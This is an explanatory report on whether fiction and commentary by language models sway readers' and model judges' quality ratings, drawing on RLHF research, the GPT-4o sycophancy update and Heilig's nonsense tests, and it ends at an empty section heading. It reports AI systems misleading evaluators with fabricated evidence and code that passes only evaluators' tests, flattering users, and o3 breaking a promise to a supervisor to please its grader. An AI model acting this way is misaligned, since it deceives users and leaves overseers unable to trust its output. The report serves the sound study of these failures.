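# How fiction and commentary written by language models can sway readers' judgements of its quality

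## What it means for a text to sway judgements of its own quality

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting it piece by piece from patterns in a huge body of earlier writing. People judge the short stories and forum comments these models write by rating them, voting on them, awarding them prizes or just saying what they think. In this report, any of these is a quality judgement, and whoever makes it is an evaluator, whether a lay reader, an editor, a contest judge or another model. Companies also train their models on such judgements, rewarding the outputs that people approve of. This raises the question of whether praise for a model's writing reflects its quality, or whether training has also taught the model to win praise that the writing doesn't deserve.

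A small example comes from "Fifty Minutes", a story by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. In *Experiments With Opus 4.6′s Fiction*, the fiction writer Bjartur describes giving the model all his own stories to read and then asking it for one. The narrator is a therapy chatbot that has secretly become the most intelligent being in the known universe and spends its days listening to a client named Todd. In one session Todd repeats what his girlfriend Jessica told him: she doesn't need him to cry with her, she just needs him "to not leave the room". The narrator calls this "a small, perfect sentence" and says it is better than most novels.

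The same model wrote both the line and, a few words away, the narrator's praise of it. A reader who thinks Jessica's line was rather good may have formed that opinion alone or taken it from the narrator. The concern is that the latter could happen on a large scale. A model that training has pushed towards winning approval might fill its fiction with features that raise readers' opinion of it without making it any better, and neither the readers nor the developers would necessarily know. Nothing in "Fifty Minutes" shows that the compliment works this way. One commenter under Bjartur's post found the story moving, and another rated it zero compared with the best of Bjartur's own fiction.

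### Framing from outside and from inside

Framing is anything that indicates how an evaluator should take a text. It can come from outside the text, most importantly from the authorship label, which is what the evaluator hears about who or what wrote it. It can also come from cues in the text, which are features that signal quality or invite sympathy, such as the narrator's compliment to Jessica.

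In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a story on X with both a label identifying it as AI writing and a recommendation. An unreleased model had written it in response to a request for a "metafictional literary short story about AI and grief" (metafiction is fiction about its own making). Altman introduced it by saying that this was the first time AI writing had really struck him. The Guardian reprinted the story the next day. *Literature Is Not a Vibe*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, recounts that a link at the top of the Guardian's page led to a response by the novelist Jeanette Winterson, whose headline called the story beautiful and moving. Guardian readers could therefore see the label and a recommendation before they began the story.

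In that first sentence the narrator admits to working under instructions: be metafictional, be literary, be about AI and grief, "and above all, be original". Altman's prompt had not asked for originality. Max Norman noticed the discrepancy in The Drift's *Close reading ChatGPT's "metafiction"*, as did the narrative theorist Stefan Iversen in a Project Narrative podcast episode (2025), who attributed it to training and hidden instructions that outsiders cannot inspect. Whatever its origin, the phrase presents originality as the quality to look for. The narrator later concedes that readers may feel cheated on learning that the characters don't exist, but says that this tension is "part of the design", which presents their disappointment in advance as an intended effect.

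Iversen also said that when he first read the phrase "a democracy of ghosts", he admired it as inventive and even original. The phrase comes from Nabokov's novel *Pnin*, so his judgement of its quality was mistaken in a way anyone can check. But the narrator's talk of originality may not have caused the mistake, because Iversen could have made it just by not recalling the line. It is much harder to identify what caused undeserved praise than to find examples of it.

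Labels can also lower readers' opinion of a text. Messingschlager and Appel (2022), in *Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation*, gave people the same human-written short stories but told some of them that an AI was the author. Those readers reported less absorption in stories of everyday life, though not in science fiction. A cue in the text may therefore raise readers' opinion of a story while its label lowers it. A cue can also act as an authorship label, as when a narrator mentions "my training data".

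### Social actors

Readers may be swayed by a fictional chatbot's opinion, or judge the chatbot leniently, because they treat it as a social actor. A social actor is something people respond to as they would to a person, whether or not it has a mind or intentions. Reeves and Nass (1996) argued in *The Media Equation* that people respond to computers and television this way, even when they know these are not people.

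Their best-known experiment concerned politeness. Twenty-two experienced computer users each worked with a text-only computer that presented twenty facts, gave a test, marked the answers and then displayed praise of its own performance. Half the participants evaluated the computer on that same machine and half on another one across the room. Those who used the same machine rated the computer higher on twenty of twenty-two adjectives, much as people are kinder about a colleague's work when the colleague asks than when someone else does. Afterwards every participant denied that they would ever change an evaluation to be polite to a computer, and none reported having thought about the programmer.

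The explanation concerns only how people respond to the computer. The computer followed a script that gave everyone the same facts in the same order, so the effect came entirely from the people. The claim that readers treat a language model as a social actor therefore does not depend on whether the model has feelings.

However, Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people and found no effect. Both groups gave an average score of 5.7, where the original averages had been 5.6 and 4.5. This counts against Reeves and Nass's view that the response is automatic and universal, which they held because human brains evolved when anything that behaved socially really was a person. Heyselaar suspects that the effect occurs with new technology and wears off, but also suggests that people may now assume all computers share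 data, in which case both groups may have been polite. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* acknowledges the failed replication but predicts that the effect will hold for chatbots, which are still new and have far richer social signals than a 1990s desktop. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) reviews research that gives some support to a mixed picture, in which people trust polite-seeming systems more but become less polite towards AI over the course of an interaction.

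Even if the effect holds at full strength, the experiment applies only loosely to fiction. The computer praised itself to both groups, so the difference between them measures politeness towards whoever is asking, not whether self-praise works. Someone who rates a story on a web form is in the same position as the participant who crossed the room.

A finding that Nass (1992) reported in the talk *Computers Are Social Actors* is a closer fit. People who evaluate computers treat praise of others as more valid than praise of oneself. If readers do the same with narrators, a narrator should gain more by admiring someone else's prose than by boasting about its own. The narrator of "Fifty Minutes" is rude about its own novel and lavishly praises Jessica's sentence. The praise reads as generosity towards another person, but the model that wrote it also wrote the sentence. Applying the finding to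 narrators is only a conjecture, and Nass's finding concerned the performance of computers, not fiction.

### Persuasion, manipulation and four marks

Influence is not wrong in itself. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, distinguish its forms by whether the target can see them. Rational persuasion offers people reasons they can think over, while coercion removes every acceptable option but one. Both happen in the open. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly steering someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying. Manipulators may lie, but they can also play on guilt or desire without creating a false belief. The paper contrasts a nutrition label, which gives diners something to reflect on, with a cafeteria that puts healthy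 food at eye level, which is plausibly manipulating its customers even if it does them good.

The narrator's "perfect" praises Jessica's line without giving a reason, whereas a critic might say that the line works because Todd has been fretting about how to perform his feelings. Readers can see the word but may not notice its effect on their opinion, and the definition depends on whether that effect is hidden. Susser and colleagues hold that once people know about an influence, it becomes one more thing they weigh, so a reader who notices the compliment and discounts it has escaped its influence.

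The word "intentionally" is the bigger obstacle. If a model has no intentions, then on this account its stories cannot manipulate anyone, whatever effect they have on readers. A definition for model-written text therefore cannot depend on intention. Manipulation here means influence that changes a judgement through something other than the merits being judged, and that the evaluator does not notice or would not accept.

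*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) divides manipulation into four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. A model trained on approval meets this criterion almost automatically, since its reward for a story depends on somebody's opinion of the story, or on another model's imitation of that opinion. Meeting it is almost no evidence of manipulation, because the same training also rewards better writing.

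Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is attempting to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. A system may not be attempting anything, but a reader can still be unaware of how it influences them. Carroll and colleagues do not specify whether the person must be unaware of how the system decides, how its developers trained it, or that a machine is involved at all. Someone who reads a model's story under a human byline is unaware of all three. Covertness remains central to recent definitions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, while *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation.

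Harm is the most awkward of the four. On one account that Carroll and colleagues review, an action harms someone who would have been better off on balance without it. By that standard, overrating a free story barely harms the reader, but it does harm a writer who loses a prize to that story, even if she has never read it. Another account, which rests partly on bypassing a person's rational deliberation, is so broad that its proposers concede it might cover a story that plays on emotions, which would include a good part of literature.

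A story can meet all three of these marks without any intention behind it. The remaining mark is intent, which Carroll and colleagues define more weakly than the word suggests. They count a system as intending a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective, and they say this implies nothing about minds or moral status. The definition is meant to separate systematic patterns from flukes, so a single story can't establish intent. Stronger evidence would be a model that dropped the compliments after learning that judges marked them down, and replaced them with something the judges liked.

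### Where the influence comes from

If a cue raises readers' opinion of a story, it could do so in at least three ways, which call for different remedies.

A model's tendency to sway judgements of its own writing may be a habit left by training. Raters like something, training reinforces it, and the model then does it everywhere. Carroll and colleagues give the example that language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, possibly because authoritative wording led human raters to approve wrong answers. A narrator who announces the story's theme could be a similar habit in fiction. Models might also pick up such habits without reward, by imitation, since the novels in their training data contain plenty of manipulation to copy.

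The model may instead tend to favour certain themes. The writer Gwern, whose remarks appear in the Hacker News thread *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, argued that many of the contest entries were veiled allegories about chatbots that deserve more freedom. One commenter replied that the obsession was probably the reader's, and that Senator McCarthy would have found communism in half of the same stories. Even if Gwern is right, a theme differs from a bid for praise, since it could change what readers think about AI without changing their opinion of the story.

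The third possibility is a person who uses the model to impress. Altman chose which story to show the world, and his company had a model to promote. Bjartur had no such motive, but Claude gave him two stories, and he posted the one that tried to be funny, which seemed slightly better to him. Even that mild selection makes "Fifty Minutes" evidence about Bjartur's taste as well as about Claude. Carroll and colleagues treat deliberate human use of AI to manipulate as a separate subject. This separation makes sense because each possibility leaves different evidence. A training habit should appear across unrelated prompts, whoever is asking, and a thematic leaning should appear in stories whose prompts never raised the theme. The effect of human selection disappears when someone publishes every output.

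### The case that nothing is wrong

Fiction is meant to influence its readers. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) summarises a school of literary theory, associated with James Phelan and Richard Walsh, that treats fiction as communication. Readers enter the story and care about its characters as if they were people, while knowing that someone invented them for a purpose. On this view, the influence is open and welcome, because people read novels in order to experience it. Carroll and colleagues say that a person who is aware of an influence and meaningfully assents to it has been persuaded, not manipulated.

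The narrator's compliment then looks like ordinary craft, because a narrator's verdicts reveal the narrator's character. In "Fifty Minutes", a mind that unifies physics while its client rambles is astonished by a remark from a woman it scores at 97, on a scale where the median is 101. That contrast is the joke, and arguably the point of the story. If a human had written it, hardly anyone would have suspected a trick.

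On this view, it also doesn't matter that the author feels nothing. *LLMs and Literature* argues that nobody has to hold a grudge to write convincingly about grudges. In *Can OpenAI do creative writing?*, the journalist Ingram quotes and largely agrees with Winterson's case for the OpenAI story, which is that machines cannot feel but can be "taught what feeling feels like". The commenter who found "Fifty Minutes" moving knew that a model had written it. If anyone is judging something other than the text, it may be the hostile critic. Norman finds it hard to care about the narrator's grief because the model doesn't care, an objection that would not apply if the byline named a person.

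Norman also criticises the sentences, citing a heart "at rest" that has an "anxious" pulse. Iversen and Phelan, who discussed the story together on Project Narrative, tried a sympathetic reading before they turned to its faults. They concluded that the grieving Mila and her lost Kai never come alive as characters, largely because the narrator keeps reminding readers that it made them up. For these two readers, the story's self-commentary prevented the feeling it was meant to produce.

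The defence of fiction holds for most of what fiction does. If the power to move people is one of a story's merits, readers can legitimately think highly of a story because it moved them. But readers agreed only to be moved, and a contest judge deciding how good a story is has not agreed to take the verdict from the story itself.

Phelan's theory, in which readers keep a character separate from its author, is also harder to apply to fiction by a chatbot about a chatbot. When a chatbot writes a chatbot narrator who pleads that it is trapped and that no one can hear it, readers' sympathy for the narrator can extend to the author, and they might criticize the story less out of something like tact. One commenter under Bjartur's post noticed this appeal to sympathy and distrusted it, saying that Claude seemed to be trying to convince people that it had a rich inner life it wasn't allowed to express.

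### What a charge of manipulation would have to show

To show that a suspicious passage sways judgements of a story's quality, researchers must first show that evaluators rate the same story lower without it. They must then show that the passage doesn't raise ratings simply by making the story better. If cutting a narrator's compliment makes the scene duller, the compliment was part of what made the scene good, and the lower ratings reflect a real loss. The compliment would seem to be swaying judgement if it raised ratings of a flat sentence as much as those of a fine one, or if it raised scores without making readers enjoy the story more.

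The remaining condition is that the evaluators missed the influence or are unwilling to accept it once they learn of it. Susser and colleagues say that people who discover they have been manipulated feel played. But if evaluators are asked about the influence, their answers can be wrong in either direction. In Reeves and Nass's politeness experiment, every participant confidently denied an effect that showed up in their ratings, while Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people whether an AI changed their behaviour can itself prompt a yes. Researchers also disagree about how much a proven case would matter. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so any loss of autonomy needs separate evidence.

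## Training on human approval: an experiment with known answers

Researchers can compare evaluators' opinions of a model's work with its actual quality when the task has right answers, as factual questions and programming problems do, but not when the task is writing a story. The best-known study of whether training on human approval teaches models to win undeserved approval therefore used a reading test and a set of programming problems.

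### From choices to scores

Approval training starts with a model that has already learned to imitate text. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict them. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the last stage, which is the reinforcement learning in RLHF, the first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Human ratings are too slow and expensive for this stage, so it relies on the reward model's predictions of what people would choose.

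The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats as the canonical basis for a reward model. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength, which people's choices reflect imperfectly. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

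Suppose raters prefer story A to story B 60% of the time, and story B to story C 75% of the time. The formula puts A ahead of B by ln(60/40), or 0.405, and B ahead of C by ln(75/25), or 1.099. A is therefore 1.504 ahead of C, and the formula predicts that raters would choose A over C about 82% of the time, even though nobody has compared the two. To fit a reward model, developers look for the scores that make people's actual choices most probable.

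The formula does not include people's reasons for their choices. A story's score rises when a rater picks it, whether for its plot or because the narrator admired a line.

### How a slight preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how the last stage of training affects a bias in the raters' choices. They studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong, but the mathematics applies to any feature of an answer. Training normally maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities add to one, where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours answers with high rewards.

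In a hypothetical case, a tenth of a model's stories have a narrator who praises a line, as in "Fifty Minutes", and raters prefer these stories to otherwise equal ones 55% of the time. The reward gap is then ln(55/45), or about 0.2, so each unit of β multiplies the odds of such praise by about 1.22.

| Training pressure (β) | Stories with a compliment |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 12% |
| 5 | 23% |
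| 10 | 45% |
| 20 | 86% |

These figures are invented for illustration. The raters' preference stays at 55 to 45 throughout, yet the compliment goes from rare to routine. Training increases real merits in the same way, and faster if raters prefer them more strongly. If raters preferred well-built plots 75% of the time, each unit of β would triple the odds that a story has one. Approval training should therefore improve a model's fiction wherever raters recognise good writing and the model already produces some of it.

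A feature can also win most comparisons and still become rarer. Shapira and colleagues show that when training changes the model only slightly, the direction of the change depends on the average of the log-odds, so a few heavy defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. If raters favoured the compliment by 55 to 45 in nine pairs out of ten, but found it so ridiculous in the tenth that only 10% chose it, the average would fall just below zero and compliments would become slightly rarer.

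To see how often real reward models score agreement with a mistaken user above correction, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then had an ordinary model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they chose from more responses, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. Selection had this effect without further training, so someone who generates ten stories and posts a favourite is selecting in a similar but milder way.

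The bias comes from the human raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites evidence that raters tend to prefer responses that match a user's views, and proposes that changes in the raters' own state are another source of bias.

### A reading test and a programming test

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this kind of training makes wrong answers more convincing to real people. Their reading task used QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. The model had to choose between a right answer and a tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. Small groups of people with no time limit had already settled which answer was right. Their programming task used problems from the APPS collection, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every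 test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

They trained two small open models with three different rewards. For reading, one reward model imitated people who had judged arguments about such passages, and a more general one imitated users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers watched people check programs and found that each person wrote only 2.4 simple tests on average. The training therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This crude stand-in predicted an evaluator's verdict with a correlation of 0.59, almost as well as a second evaluator's verdict did (0.63).

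The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, including teachers, writers and editors, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per answer, with the passage in front of them. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Each task used 250 questions, and the evaluators judged answers produced before and after training without knowing which were which.

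Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their work more.

| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted as right | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

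With the specific reward, the readers ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

Changes in the texts explain some of this. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the original's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The original model sometimes argued for one answer at the start of a text and the other at the end, while the trained model argued consistently for one answer and made subtler errors of reasoning.

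The trained model's programs had fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for first. They were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests, which faulty programs now often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program for that problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but was less convincing, because its tidy layout made the mistake easy to find.

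Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It had been almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage its work, but it did little better than guessing on these programs. A model that has picked up convincing habits may not show the same internal signs as one trained to deceive.

### Hurried raters and unusual training

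Few people can read 3,700 words in three minutes, so the evaluators had to search the passage for relevant parts and rely on the model's argument. The time limit was the same before and after training, so it cannot alone explain the difference, but it probably made the difference larger. Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit, so their results do not show whether half an hour would have removed the effect.

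Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors when judging the trained model's work, so the effect did not come from a few gullible people. Evaluators did not put in less effort either. Readers used their full three minutes with both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, 558 seconds compared with 540. When the researchers rewarded a model for correctness instead, it became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

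The training set-up is a bigger problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model in training. They estimated that 86 to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model did not get the passage at all. Since neither model could usually tell which answer was right, the training could do little except reward arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, each of their models learned to give a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

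They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70%, whereas the original model had stayed near 50%. Even when they restored the shortened passages but kept the other changes, the reward no longer rose to the detriment of accuracy, although the model learned little. The original effect therefore seems fragile. However, they re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human ratings. In a milder version of the fault, the programming experiment's code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions.

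Wen's team replied that they had left the information out deliberately. They argued that hurried people cannot check a long article either, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They also pointed out that they had never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. That is a reasonable defence against the charge that they built a deceptive model on purpose. It is a much weaker defence of their claim to have studied a standard training process, since a developer who wanted correct answers would let the reward model see the passage, and the published paper doesn't mention that theirs could not.

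The human results still show, more narrowly, that when a model can't find the truth and its judge can't check it, training can produce arguments that also mislead people who have the evidence in front of them.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar mixture of higher approval and worse content. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the training also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Of these, empty rhetoric is the most likely to appear in a short story.

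### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback can teach models to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on feedback from their users. They distinguish such training from standard RLHF, which uses paid annotators. Someone rating a reply in their own conversation has a stake in being told they are right. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, partly because that person favours answers that match their beliefs.

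In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that was trained partly on this kind of feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

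Before releasing the update, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing version. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. OpenAI had used approval both to help train the model and to judge it, and could not tell from favourable ratings whether users liked better answers or more flattering ones.

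This was a product failure, and no controlled experiment isolated its cause. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the new ratings probably amplified the shift. The flattery was also aimed at users and their ideas, whereas a narrator's praise for a line in its own story has a different purpose, if it has one.

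### Models that follow their grader

The models in Wen's experiment could have learned persuasive habits without representing anyone's preferences. A model would come closer to having intent, in Carroll and colleagues' weak sense, if it changed its behaviour when its beliefs about the judge changed.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run, which had included no safety training. Because a model might treat a prompt describing its grader's preferences as false or as a test, the researchers instead trained two copies of each version further on thousands of invented documents, including news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted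 honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference in the copies' behaviour shows how strongly the model follows the grader's preferences when they conflict with the developer's.

In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then can't finish its programming task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that a late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. The larger change was the drop in dishonesty when it believed that the grader rewarded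 honesty.

The grader's influence also tended to grow during training on trivial choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Preferences between the other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. As a check, Højmark and colleagues applied the method to models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, although it did poorly on a model trained to please users.

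These results come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, with documents describing an automated grader of code. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, because a model may take its grader into account in one setting and not in another. To test this in fiction, researchers could train two copies of a model on documents that disagree about whether judges like narrators who praise a line, then count the compliments in each copy's stories. If the copies differed, that would be evidence that the model was writing for its judges, but it would not show that the compliments misled readers.

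### Fiction has no answer key

Wen and colleagues knew which answers were wrong, so they could count how many of the wrong ones people accepted. Without that knowledge, they would have seen only that approval rose by 6 to 14 points, and could reasonably have concluded that training had made the models better. Anyone who trains a model on readers' opinions of its stories has no correct answers to check against, and could draw the same conclusion.

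The fault that Chandna and colleagues found is also closer to what is normal for fiction. A reward model for reading questions can check an argument against the passage if its developers supply it, but a reward model for stories has no equivalent document. Model judges don't solve this, since they may also favour prose that merely sounds literary. But a story that training has made more moving may simply be better, whereas a persuasive argument for a wrong answer is plainly a failure.

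More time and expertise can settle a reading question, which is how the people behind QuALITY got their right answers, but might not settle a disagreement about fiction. The two commenters who disagreed about "Fifty Minutes" could reread it as often as they liked without finding a line that proves either of them wrong.

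## Model judges that reward literary-sounding nonsense

Fiction has no right answers, but a meaningless sentence comes close to being a wrong one. If an evaluator rates such a sentence's literary quality highly, it is probably responding to something other than the sentence's merits. Christoph Heilig used this idea to test model judges, the language models that score texts in place of human readers.

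### A street scene in stranger and stranger words

Heilig leads a research group on early Christian stories at LMU Munich's faculty of Protestant theology, according to *The discourse around AI has quasi-religious overtones* (LMU, 2025). In August 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, he published a critique of the model's fiction. He objected to sentences that sounded literary but were incoherent, and argued that training had optimised them to win approval from other language models rather than from human readers. Claude also judged some of this prose to be literary, so the preference did not seem limited to OpenAI's models.

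Heilig's next experiment, made public in March 2026, tested the judges directly. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, he asked GPT models to score three deliberately plain sentences out of ten for literary quality. In them, a man walks along a street in the rain and notices a surveillance camera. Heilig then gave the models increasingly far-fetched versions, using words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. He repeated the tests many times, which matters because a model can score the same text differently on different occasions.

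The most extreme versions were almost complete nonsense. One began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and went on to describe photons that whispered prayers. Götterdämmerung is the twilight of the gods, best known from Wagner's opera, and a cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data, so nothing can bleed through it. A judge who prefers this version isn't choosing a better telling of the same scene, because the man, the street and the rain are no longer in it.

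The models consistently rated the nonsense higher. Heilig found the effect in versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and it persisted when he switched on their reasoning modes, in which a model writes out its thoughts before it answers. A model can use this reasoning to find things to admire in the sentence about the hash, though reasoning might also have helped it spot the nonsense, since anyone who tries to put that sentence into plain words soon gets stuck. Heilig also added nonsense to arguments, which sometimes raised GPT's evaluation of them and sometimes lowered it.

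The comparison is a little unfair to the judges, because the plain text has almost no literary qualities and many people would also give it a low score or prefer a version with some atmosphere. The wins by nonsensical versions are more troubling, but The Star does not report their margin. Researchers would also need people to score the same versions to know how far the models depart from human taste. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who took no part in the experiment, told AFP that he wasn't sure humans were so very different. He was more worried about places where models make decisions with little supervision, such as academic journals that use them to review submissions.

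OpenAI may have noticed the problem. After his August critique, Heilig saw GPT describe some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment" and inferred that someone at the company had modified the model to recognise them. He may be right, but the model could also have learned the phrases from public discussion of his work, or "literary experiment" could just be a polite description of strange prose. If OpenAI did make such a change, the later results suggest that it addressed particular phrases but not the underlying weakness.

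### Eyeball kicks

Heilig's sentences exaggerate a style that models also use when asked for a story. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described this style in the essay "Hydrogen Jukeboxes" (2025), which discusses fiction by R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and by the unreleased OpenAI model that wrote the story about AI and grief. The essay criticizes these models for cramming their prose with "eyeball kicks", a term from the poet Allen Ginsberg. An eyeball kick is a flashy move that catches the reader's attention at once, often by pairing two things that don't belong together.

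The technique can work very well. The essay's title comes from Ginsberg's "Howl", in which people in a bar listen to the crack of doom on a "hydrogen jukebox". The phrase seems absurd until the reader thinks of the hydrogen bomb, and then the whole line makes sense.

A sentence from the OpenAI story shows what happens when striking images follow each other too quickly. It begins, "There is a prompt like a spell". This comparison works because prompts and spells both use words to make something happen, and the exact wording matters in both. After repeating the prompt, the narrator says that "the rest of this is scaffolding". The word "scaffolding" suggests structure and modesty, and makes sense until one asks what it refers to. Builders take scaffolding away when they finish a building, but "the rest of this" is the story itself, so it is hard to say what would remain.

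The narrator then mentions "protagonists cut from whole cloth", which changes the metaphor from construction to tailoring. To make something up out of whole cloth is to invent it entirely, so the phrase is a reasonable pun about fictional people. In the last phrase, "emotions dyed and draped over sentences", the cloth stands for the emotions instead of the characters, and the sentences are whatever lies underneath. The idea is that the narrator applies feeling to the prose as decoration, but "dyed" adds little except a sound that matches "draped".

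The sentence means that somebody asked for a story about AI and grief and the narrator made one up. Unlike the bleeding hash, it can be paraphrased, but its images barely build on one another, and some of them conflict. A judge who looks for literary devices will find a simile, a pun and three or four metaphors, but one who asks how they fit together will be less impressed.

The LessWrong post *they took my job* similarly criticises this kind of prose as an imitation of what vivid writing is supposed to sound like. But it adds that human authors sometimes write badly in the same way, even in famous, best-selling novels such as *This Is How You Lose the Time War*. A model could therefore have learned the style from published books, or from human raters who like it, even if no model judge rewarded it.

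Some of the stranger sentences may be due to temperature, a setting that controls how readily a model chooses less likely words. In *GPT-5 has a temperature issue*, a user of OpenAI's forum says they think a high temperature made GPT-5's stories drift into "light nonsense". Setting the temperature to zero seemed to solve most of the problem, but the user had also switched to a different version of the model, so either change could have been responsible. Temperature affects how a model writes, but it doesn't explain why GPT models consistently gave high scores to nonsense that Heilig had written for them.

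### How a judge's taste could spread

Heilig's larger worry is that models could pass this bias on to one another through training. If a developer trains a model on the scores of a judge that overrates literary-sounding nonsense, the model's stories will contain more of it. That model may then judge the next one's stories and pass on the same bias. After a few rounds, models could be writing prose that other models rate highly and people find incoherent, without anyone having intended it.

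Good evidence supports parts of this. Developers use models in place of human raters, and *What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026) cites research showing that model-generated preferences can substitute for human feedback in RLHF. Heilig's experiment suggests that at least one family of models overrates nonsense. The mathematics that Shapira and colleagues worked out for human raters applies equally to a model judge, so training should amplify the judge's preferences too.

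Heilig conjectured from GPT-5's prose that its training had relied on judges of this kind, but one can't tell from the prose which judges OpenAI used for fiction or how much their scores counted. The effect persisted up to GPT-5.4. This could be a feedback loop in which each version passes its preference for nonsense to the next, or, more simply, successive versions could be learning from much of the same data. A steady increase in the scores for nonsense would be stronger evidence of a loop.

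Another possible explanation is that human raters preferred showy sentences during GPT-5's training, and the model learned both to write such sentences and to score them highly. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same writing prompts, with human readers scoring one copy's stories and a model judge scoring the other's. If only the second copy drifted towards nonsense, the model judge would be the cause.

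### Two hundred stories without labels

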